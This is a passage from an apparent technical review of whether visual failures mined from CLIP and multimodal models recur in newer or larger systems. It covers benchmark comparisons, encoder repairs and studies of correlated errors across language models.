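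The newer encoders make it easier to separate the effect of model size from other improvements. The three encoders with 0.1 billion parameters all take images at the same resolution, and the score rises from 45.1% for the oldest to 62.4% for the newest. Within the Perception Encoder family, going from 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters raises the score by another 27 points, but raises the score on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 5. The larger version also takes higher-resolution images, so model size may not explain the whole gain.

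A very large model isn't necessary. EVA, an encoder with 17.5 billion parameters, scored 88.9%, about the same as the Perception Encoder with 0.3 billion. However, the smaller encoder benefited indirectly from a larger model, because it was trained partly to imitate the 1.9-billion version.

ImageNet-A is now close to solved. The best encoder scores slightly higher than the 90% or so that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their graduate students would get. The newer encoders were trained on billions of web images, which could include some of the ImageNet-A photographs, along with captions that name the animal or object. This overlap might explain some of the improvement, but probably not the large differences between encoders trained on similar amounts of web data.

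### Larger CLIP models and CLIP-blind pairs

Progress on CLIP-blind pairs was slower, at least until 2024. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten CLIP-type encoders on its nine visual patterns, with 15 pairs of captioned images per pattern. The table below shows the results for six of the encoders, all using images of 224 by 224 pixels. The last four columns show how many of the 15 pairs each encoder passed.

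| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | All pairs | State | Color | Viewpoint | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L) | 428 | 19.3% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| MetaCLIP (ViT-L) | 428 | 23.7% | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| MetaCLIP (ViT-H) | 986 | 25.2% | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| SigLIP | 877 | 37.8% | 8 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| DFN (ViT-H) | 986 | 39.3% | 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| EVA-02 | 5,045 | 33.3% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

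Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs, so even the best score is not very good. The researchers concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, color and state (such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind).

That conclusion depends on whether progress means a higher final score or a larger gain. DFN passed six more viewpoint pairs than OpenAI's CLIP, but only two more color pairs. Color looks closer to solved mostly because CLIP was already better at it. A difference of two or three pairs could easily be luck, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns against interpreting the scores for individual patterns from single runs.

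The overall scores, based on 135 pairs, are more reliable and suggest that training mattered more than size. The larger MetaCLIP has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one but passed only two more pairs (34 instead of 32). DFN has the same design and number of parameters as the larger MetaCLIP and passed 53. EVA-02 is about five times as large as DFN and passed 45, although the difference between those two could be due to chance.

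Using larger images didn't help much either, changing the overall score by between −4.5 and +0.7 percentage points for the three encoders tested at two image sizes. By contrast, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* lists higher reported scores for CLIP's ViT-L with three methods that retrain it using feedback from an image generator. At least some of CLIP's failures on these pairs can therefore be fixed without a larger encoder.

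We would expect OpenAI's CLIP to do worst even if all the encoders were equally good, because the researchers mined the original pairs from its ViT-L version. But the effect seems modest, since MetaCLIP, which has the same design and size but wasn't used for the mining, passed only six more pairs.

### Newer multimodal models on the same questions

Multimodal language models have improved much more on MMVP, the set of questions about these pairs. In 2024, the best scores in *Eyes Wide Shut?* were 40.7% for Gemini and 38.7% for GPT-4V, where a pair counted only if the model answered both questions correctly. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 70.7% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66.7% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. All of these scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 150, so the 2025 scores probably follow the same rule. If they counted single questions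 instead, the improvement would be much smaller.

If the scores are pair scores, GPT-4V failed on 92 pairs and its successor, GPT-4o, failed on 44. At most 48% of GPT-4V's failures therefore recurred in GPT-4o, and only if GPT-4V had also failed on all 44 of those pairs.

Judging by the volunteers' scores, people get about 92% of the pairs right, so the best models of early 2025 still failed on well over three times as many pairs as people did. The questions had been public for more than a year, so some of the improvement could come from models having seen them in training.

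*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on tasks that expose weaknesses in multimodal systems. On one group of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.3%, while GPT-5 scored 42.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 48.3%. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 22.1% and the 235-billion-parameter version scored 29.7%, a smaller gain than Gemini's. On another group, GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (72.4% versus 71.1%).

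These scores fit the pattern among the CLIP encoders, where newer training often made a bigger difference than size. But averages can hide new failures. If a later model correctly answered 40 questions that its predecessor got wrong, but missed 10 that its predecessor got right, its total score would show only a gain of 30.

### Searching each new model again

Re-mining the newer model can reveal failures that a fixed set of questions misses, but it doesn't show whether the old ones persist.

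Jain, Yang and colleagues ran such searches in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*. They trained one multimodal model, the questioner, to ask another model questions that it would get wrong, using 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO. The questioner received a reward for each question:

reward = D × V × (1 − C) − P

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. D is higher for questions unlike those already asked, and P is a penalty for invalid questions. The questioner therefore gets the highest reward for new kinds of valid question that the target gets wrong. Without the novelty terms, the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many" questions.

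For comparison, Jain and colleagues tried expert iteration, a simpler method that fine-tunes the questioner on its successful questions over five rounds. The table shows the percentage of valid questions that each target got wrong. The questioner was Qwen2.5-VL with either 3 or 7 billion parameters.

| Target | Reward training, 3B questioner | Reward training, 7B questioner | Expert iteration, 3B questioner | Expert iteration, 7B questioner |
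|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6 | 54.3 | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4 | 39.0 | 23.7 | 26.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest and largest target, did best in every column. Even the trained questioner made it fail on 29.4% of questions, less than the 32.2% on which an untrained questioner made Qwen2.5-VL-3B fail.

It is less clear from the table whether size or generation made the difference. The first two targets differ in size but belong to the same generation, while the last two are nearly the same size but a generation apart. With reward training, most of the improvement came with the new generation, and the stronger questioner got more failures from the 7B target than from the 3B one. With expert iteration, most of it came with the increase in size. The two methods produce different types of question, and size may help more with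 some types than with others.

The failure rates also depend on the questioner's skill. Replacing the 3B questioner with the 7B one raised Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate from 29.4% to 39.0%. A company that improves its questioner along with its models could therefore see a constant failure rate even as the models get better.

The targets evidently received different questions. Jain and colleagues don't state outright that they trained a separate questioner for each target, but the reward depends on the target's answers. The share of valid questions also varied with the target, from 81.9% to 85.1% for the 3B questioner with reward training. Validity depends only on the question and the photograph, so identical questions would have given identical shares. This is re-mining, so the 29.4% doesn't measure how many of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's individual failures would recur in Qwen3-VL-8B. Jain and colleagues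 could measure that by asking Qwen3-VL-8B the questions that the smaller model got wrong.

### Which skills stay hard?

Jain and colleagues also sorted the questions by the skills they require. Some skills are universally hard, while others are model-specific, meaning that the failure rate varies a lot between targets. These are some of the failure rates from reward training, in percent:

| Skill | Questioner | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
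|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing signs | 3B | 57.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Recognizing signs | 7B | 60.2 | 49.6 | 60.6 |
| Recognizing user interfaces | 3B | 56.6 | 60.9 | 23.5 |
| Recognizing user interfaces | 7B | 54.9 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Judging what is next to what | 3B | 51.4 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| Judging what is next to what | 7B | 50.5 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
| Detecting fine-grained differences | 3B | 58.2 | 44.4 | 12.2 |

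Between the two larger targets, the failure rate for signs hardly changed with one questioner and rose with the other. Logos show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better at judging what is next to what with both questioners, so this is probably a real improvement.

The result for user interfaces shows that a skill can look solved because the questions are too easy. With the 3B questioner, Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate was less than half that of the other targets. The 7B questioner found harder questions about the same skill, and Qwen3-VL-8B's advantage almost disappeared. The low rate for fine-grained differences could have the same explanation, since it was measured only with the weaker 3B questioner.

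Some of these rates may also be imprecise. Jain and colleagues included skills with as few as 21 questions, and a failure rate of 50% on 21 questions has a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%. They then picked the skills with the highest minimum failure rates and those with the biggest differences, which favors skills whose results were extreme by chance.

A bigger concern is the AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with human annotators on only 75% of 1,200 verdicts about whether an answer was wrong. The disagreements presumably run in both directions, but they are nearly as numerous as the recorded failures for Qwen3-VL-8B. Signs, logos and labels top the list of universally hard skills, and the judge could easily misread them too and mark correct answers as failures. Having people recheck the failures in these categories would show how many are real.

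All three targets and both questioners come from the same developer. A weakness shared by the whole Qwen family might come from its training data and be absent in other large models.

### Two sizes of the same model

Duan and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL, so the models differed in size but not in generation. The 32-billion-parameter version had 19.8% to 29.4% fewer joint failures than the 8-billion-parameter version. Joint failures are errors that appear only when both the image and the text are altered.

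The search starts only from inputs that the model under test gets right, so each version had its own set. The larger version's set probably included some difficult inputs that the smaller version got wrong. If so, the comparison understates the larger version's advantage.

Replay would be easy here because the altered images and texts don't depend on the tested model's answers. The software creates and filters them before it runs the model. For starting inputs that both versions get right, researchers could test the larger version on every joint failure of the smaller one.

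The study also suggests why a larger model might have fewer of these failures even if no one has fixed them specifically. For models whose probabilities were available, Duan and colleagues measured how much each change reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one. In 83.5% of joint failures, the sum of the two separate reductions was enough to predict the error. If a model starts with a bigger lead, the same reductions will change its answer less often.

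### From certain to occasional failures

An old failure may also persist as an occasional error, which a single replay will usually miss. The best evidence comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers wrote the questions by hand, so these aren't strictly mined failures, but they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 got it wrong at least once. They then built a family of four questions from each starting question. The variants change details such as the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

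The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across a family, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

It would be easy to conclude that models used to fail on these questions every time and now fail only occasionally. The way Kelly and colleagues selected the questions doesn't support this. Each of the five models had four tries at a starting question, and one error in those 20 answers was enough to keep it. If every model answered a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error would be

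1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Many of the original failures may therefore have been occasional from the start. ImageNet-A, by contrast, includes only images on which its source models failed on all ten crops. A fair test of whether failures become rarer would run the old and new models many times on the same questions.

The family score also doesn't separate random errors from questions that a model fails every time. Suppose that a model answers each question once and gets 3% wrong at random. It then gets all four questions in a family right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Now suppose instead that the model fails the same 16 of the 544 questions every time, each in a different family. Then 120 of the 136 families, or 88%, are entirely correct. The scores are almost the same, but in the second case all the failures would recur in a single replay. Repeating each question distinguishes the two cases, and Kelly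 and colleagues also define a score for this.

The comparison between stronger and weaker models is more informative. Kelly and colleagues report results for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including cheaper and faster ones. At least one of four attempts within a family succeeded 98.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Even the weaker models could therefore answer almost every type of question correctly some of the time, and the stronger models mainly differed in how reliably they did so. However, one success in four attempts is easy to achieve, because a model that guessed between two options would manage it 94% of the time.

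Occasional failures are easy to misreport. Suppose a source model fails on each of 100 mined questions 95% of the time, and a later model fails on each 5% of the time. Replaying all 100 questions once on the later model would produce about five failures, and a second replay would produce about five more, mostly on different questions. A tester who stopped after the first replay might report that five failures had persisted and 95 had disappeared, even though the later model still fails on all 100 questions at the same 5% rate.

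How much this matters depends on the use. A 5% failure rate is a clear improvement for someone who asks one question and checks the answer. A system that makes 20 such judgments in a row would still make at least one mistake about 64% of the time, if the errors are independent.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. Models from several companies answer incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, so it is less likely to remove the failures found by searching image encoders, even in newer models.

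## What causes a failure to recur in a different system?

Shared components probably explain only part of why failures recur. When researchers replace or repair CLIP's image encoder, the multimodal language models built on it improve but still fail on most CLIP-blind pairs. Language models from different companies, with no known shared components, also give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by guessing at random. Similar training data and hard inputs could explain much of this agreement, but few experiments separate the two causes.

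### Four explanations

If two systems fail because they share a faulty component, replacing the component should remove the failure, as long as developers also retrain the parts that depend on it. The two systems should also tend to fail on the same individual inputs, since the component gives both the same faulty embeddings.

Similar training data could cause the same failure in systems that share no components. Replacing a component would not remove the failure if the new one had learned from similar data. For example, image captions mostly mention what a picture shows. Few people caption a beach photograph "no dogs" or count the shells in it, so models trained on captions should have particular trouble with absence and exact numbers.

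The training objective could also cause the failures, since CLIP's encoders can drop any detail they don't need to match captions to images. If so, the same failures should appear in other contrastively trained encoders, even those trained on different data, but not in models trained to generate text or images, because those models have to reproduce the details.

Some inputs, such as a photograph of a small, half-hidden object, may be hard for any model. Unrelated models would then fail on them too, and the failures would become rarer as models improved.

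These causes can work together. For example, if the training data had enough captions that differ only in a number, like "three dogs" and "four dogs", the same contrastive objective would reward an encoder for counting.

### Adding a second image encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* includes a direct test of whether CLIP's image encoder causes the failures on CLIP-blind pairs. The researchers mixed in the output of DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, and retrained LLaVA on the mixture:

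mixed output = α × CLIP + (1 − α) × DINOv2

The table shows how the results changed with DINOv2's share of the mixture. Instruction following is the score on a benchmark from the LLaVA project.

| Share of DINOv2 | CLIP-blind pairs correct | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

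The best mixture more than tripled the score on CLIP-blind pairs but lowered the instruction-following score by 6 points. Removing CLIP entirely gave worse results on both measures than the 75% mixture. DINOv2 was not trained to match images to text, so its output is probably harder to convert into input the language model can use.

The researchers largely avoided this drawback by giving the language model both encoders' vectors, interleaved in their original spatial order. LLaVA then got 16.7% of the pairs right and scored 82.8 for instruction following. The larger number of vectors doesn't explain the gain, because with CLIP alone and larger images, LLaVA received even more (576 instead of 512) and got only 6.0% right.

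However, all these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA probably often gave the same answer for both images in a pair, so any change that made its answers vary more could raise its score towards 25%, even if the variation had nothing to do with the right detail. LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because it started near 25%. Interleaving raised its score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or from 37 pairs to 42, which could easily be luck.

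The choice of pairs also favors DINOv2, because the search kept only pairs whose images DINOv2 represents differently. But *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports similar gains from interleaving MAE or MoCoV3, which played no part in choosing the pairs. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. MoCoV3 uses a contrastive objective, but it matches altered copies of the same image rather than images to captions. If both help, matching images to captions is a more likely cause of the failures than contrastive training in general, and it involves both the objective and the data.

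### Replacing CLIP with a better encoder

A better encoder doesn't necessarily improve the system built on it by a similar amount. Geigle and colleagues trained small multimodal models with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, changing only the image encoder. SigLIP beat CLIP by 27 percentage points at classifying aircraft, but the multimodal model built on SigLIP beat the one built on CLIP by only 3 points on the same task. For food dishes, SigLIP's advantage was 2 points as a classifier and 12 points in the multimodal model.

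These gains aren't fully comparable. The classifier scores come from a public results file and probably reflect a choice among all the labels in each dataset, whereas the multimodal models chose among four. CLIP may also have classified food so well that SigLIP had little room to improve on it. Still, it would be hard to predict from the two encoders' aircraft scores that nearly all of SigLIP's advantage would disappear.

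The language model matters too. Geigle and colleagues compared three versions of MobileVLM v2 that differ only in the size of their language model, from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size on all nine sets of images, so a larger language model corrected some errors without any change to the encoder.

To test the effect of training data, they also trained one connector on ImageNet photographs with captions that named the object, and another on the same photographs with captions from a captioning model, which might write "dog" for a Keeshond. Accuracy on the classes in these photographs rose from 53.7% to 58.8% with the captions that named the object, but only to 55.1% with the vaguer ones. The images, the encoder and the language model were the same in both cases, so the wording of the captions must have made the difference.

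### Repairing CLIP's image encoder

Instead of replacing CLIP, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, tried to make its image encoder keep more detail. They started with an image generator that turns CLIP's image embeddings back into pictures. They froze the generator and trained the encoder to make its job easier, by minimizing

loss = average of ‖ε − ε_G(x_t, t, E(x))‖²

Here x is an image, E(x) is its embedding, and x_t is the image after adding an amount of noise ε that depends on t. ε_G is the generator's prediction of the noise. If the embedding doesn't record which way a dog is facing, the generator predicts the noise less accurately, so training pushes the encoder to include that detail.

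The repaired encoder correctly matched 44 of the 135 captioned CLIP-blind pairs (32.6%), up from 26 (19.3%). The gains were uneven, with correct matches rising from 3 of 15 pairs to 4 for counting and falling from 2 to 0 for orientation.

The drop on orientation is odd because, in one example the researchers show, the generator reproduced orientation better from the repaired embedding. The text encoder may be the reason, since the repair left it unchanged. If it gives "facing left" and "facing right" nearly the same embedding, a more detailed image embedding won't help CLIP choose between them. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only 15 pairs.

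A multimodal language model can use the extra detail without CLIP's text encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the repaired encoder, and it answered 31.3% of the CLIP-blind pairs correctly, compared with 24.7% with the original encoder. They took the 24.7% from another paper, but it is close to the 25.3% that Li, Koh and Du measured. The repaired encoder also raised scores on three parts of CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

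The encoder therefore probably caused some of LLaVA-1.5's failures, but 103 of the 150 pairs still failed after the repair. Li, Koh and Du had reached the same score, 31.3%, without changing the encoder, by making the model rely more on the image when choosing its words. The two methods might have corrected the same pairs or entirely different ones. If they corrected the same pairs, either a better encoder or better use of the existing one would have been enough to correct them.

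A larger improvement in the encoder also didn't guarantee a better multimodal model. Li, Zhao and colleagues list results for two other repair methods, DIVA and GenHancer. DIVA raised the encoder's score on the captioned pairs to 25.2% and GenHancer to 29.6%, but LLaVA-1.5 scored higher with DIVA's encoder (31.3%) than with GenHancer's (30.7%).

The repair supports the idea that CLIP's objective partly causes the failure, because a generative objective recovered details that contrastive training had left out. But the encoder was also trained further on new images, guided by a generator that had learned from its own large dataset. A stricter test would train two copies of CLIP on the same additional images, one with the contrastive objective and one with the generative objective.

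Comparisons between existing CLIP-type encoders suggest that training data also affect whether a failure recurs. All the encoders in *Eyes Wide Shut?* did poorly on the CLIP-blind pairs, as we would expect if training them to match images to captions caused the failure. But DFN did much better than the MetaCLIP encoder of the same design and size, and the two differ mainly in their training data.

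### Why repairing the text encoder may not be enough

As Tong and colleagues argue, most generators built on CLIP would need retraining after a repair to its text encoder, because their image models were trained on the original encoder's embeddings. Suppose a repaired encoder distinguishes "few" from "many" by changing the text states along a direction in which they hardly varied before. The matrices that Stable Diffusion applies to those states were trained with almost no variation in that direction, so the change may have no effect on the image or an arbitrary one.

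Elfatairy and colleagues got only a very small gain from putting NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fits this argument. A failure caused by the old encoder can therefore persist after researchers replace it, unless they retrain the image model with each encoder, as Wang and colleagues did.

Retraining may not always be necessary, though. Stable Diffusion can presumably draw a nearly empty shelf if it receives the right embedding. Adjusting the text encoder to produce such an embedding for "a shelf with few books" could then fix the failure without changing the image model. The adjustment to T5's embeddings that helped DeepFloyd draw a red book and a yellow vase worked roughly this way.

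Li, Zhao and colleagues show why such a repair has to keep the new embeddings compatible with the old parts. When they updated the image generator along with the encoder, the reconstruction loss fell slightly further, from 0.3378 to 0.3376, but the score on the captioned pairs was only 27.4%, compared with 32.6% when the generator stayed frozen. They attribute the lower score to the encoder drifting away from the embeddings that CLIP's text encoder had learned to match, which made it worse at connecting images to words.

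### Algorithmic monoculture

Tong and colleagues connect CLIP's widespread reuse to algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines this as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can be harmful even without such a shock.

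In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses last has to take the algorithm's second choice. A separate ranking would often have offered it a different first choice. For two equally accurate rankings, the average benefit to that firm of having its own is

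E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where σ₁ is the candidate already hired, and π₁ and π₂ are the top two candidates in the firm's own ranking. The difference π₁ − π₂ is in how valuable they would be to the firm. The last factor is 1 if the two rankings have different candidates at the top and 0 otherwise.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms ranking job candidates. They prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings but leads them to hire worse candidates on average if both use it than if both keep their own rankings. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The proof concerns the harm from sharing an algorithm, and doesn't show whether different systems that share only a component, such as CLIP, will make the same errors.

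Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested that claim, which they call the component-sharing hypothesis. Their measure is the rate at which all the models fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if their failures were unrelated:

homogenization = P(all models fail) / [P(model 1 fails) × P(model 2 fails) × …]

One test of shared data used models trained for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone was employed or had health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate samples of the same population. Failures counted as more homogeneous when all the models in a group failed the same person more often than would be expected if they failed independently. For two models, this measure is the same as lift. Shared records generally led to more homogeneous failures across three datasets and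 four types of model, even though the average error rates were nearly identical.

Sharing CLIP had the opposite effect when Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers built on CLIP had less homogeneous failures than classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the shared celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this.

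Among the classifiers built on CLIP, failures were more homogeneous when the researchers froze CLIP's weights than when they fine-tuned them for each task. So a shared component can still make failures more alike, particularly if developers leave it unchanged, as they did with the image encoder in LLaVA. But a photo of a celebrity whose hair covers their ears and neck would be hard for both classifiers however they were trained, so hard inputs probably account for some of the overlap in every group.

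A monoculture can also have advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that everyone could use a single system that combines many algorithms, and this could do at least as well as using the algorithms separately. How much combining helps depends on how often the algorithms make the same mistake.

### Shared errors without known shared parts

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced rates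 of 13% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often. But two models of average accuracy with neither in common would still agree about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement beyond random guessing has another cause.

Models with no known shared parts may still share some. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but agreement this close is hard to explain without some connection.

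More accurate models agreed more on their errors, which might mean that models become more alike as they improve. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because they account for a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, those questions could make up 30% of the recorded errors of a model with a 10% error rate, but at most 7.5% for a model with a 40% error rate.

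Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. Their baseline for how often the pair should give the same wrong answer, when at least one of them is wrong, is

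expected agreement = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and h is the average chance that two wrong answers match. They then calculated kappa. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike, judged by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' texts, and 0.086 for the least alike. The models shared errors beyond the baseline even when they wrote quite differently.

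Hard questions could still explain this result, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate. For example, two models might have nothing in common except that the same half of the questions are hard for both. Neither ever misses an easy question, and each independently gets 60% of the hard ones wrong. If h is 0.5, the formula gives an expected agreement of about 9%, but the actual agreement would be 21%. The resulting kappa of 0.14 is within the range that Tieman and Markou found.

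*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides better evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In the study, language models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. But the correlation between leading models and smaller open models was only 0.07. Given the two groups' accuracy, it could have reached about 0.49 if the open models had also failed on everything the leading models got wrong. Many of the comparisons that were hard for the leading models therefore weren't especially hard for the open ones.

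Adjusting for how difficult the open models found each comparison barely changed the correlation between the leading models. The leading models may have learned from similar data, or they may share preferences that differ from the human labellers'. Hossain and colleagues also applied one form of preference training to three open models to test whether it makes errors more alike. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this type of training objective doesn't seem to be the cause.

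Error correlations also don't measure how much two models share. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, lower than the average for leading models from different companies. In forecasting, even perfect models would have highly correlated errors. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount. This probably contributes to the average correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

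The best models fail together in some studies but not in others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 questions, while the average correlation for eight weaker models was 0.90.

Reading individual answers can help explain why models agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems that a panel of four models unanimously got wrong. In two cases, the answer was right but in a different format from the key. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. The models had probably learned the same convention from chemistry texts, but many chemists would have answered the same way.

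Whatever the cause, shared errors limit the gains from combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

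The evidence that training data causes a failure is strongest when models fail to name breeds, species and other fine categories. Probes can identify the breed from CLIP's output, and training on captions that name the object improves accuracy even with the same encoder and images. The data used to connect the encoder to the language model matter most here, so two systems with different encoders could still share this failure.

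Failures on negation also fit the training-data explanation better than the others. They persist in image generators that encode prompts with T5 or a large language model. These encoders learned by generating text, which contained plenty of negation, so neither CLIP nor contrastive training of the text encoder can explain these failures. But the image models still learned from captions, which rarely mention what is missing. Tong and colleagues suggested "blind-spots in the pretraining distributions" to explain why CLIP's failures recurred on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3. The image model's design could also be responsible. Training the same generator with and without captions that mention absent objects would help to separate these causes.

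Captions often leave out exact numbers too, but this explains counting failures less well. CLIP's text encoder is probably part of the problem in older image generators, since replacing it raised their counting scores considerably. In multimodal language models, more of the problem may lie in how the language model uses the image, because probes can recover small counts from the image encoder's output.

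Whether a system makes mistakes about left and right depends on how it uses CLIP. A multimodal language model can avoid many of these mistakes by using CLIP's patch vectors instead of its summary vector. Image generators also have trouble with positions for other reasons, such as the unreliable captions used to train DALL-E 3.

Misidentified and imagined objects seem to result more from hard inputs. Unrelated classifiers failed on the ImageNet-A photographs, and later encoders classified most of them correctly. In DASH's comparison, models with PaliGemma's type of image encoder were no more likely than others to report the same absent objects. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that multimodal language models make fewer errors of every type than older systems when describing pictures. The one type of error that remained significant suggests that these models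 sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do.

A failure that fades as models improve could be due to either hard inputs or the older models' training data. Newer models usually have both greater capability and more varied training data, and either could explain the improvement. To tell these causes apart, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same data and models of one size on different data, then run the same mined inputs on all of them.
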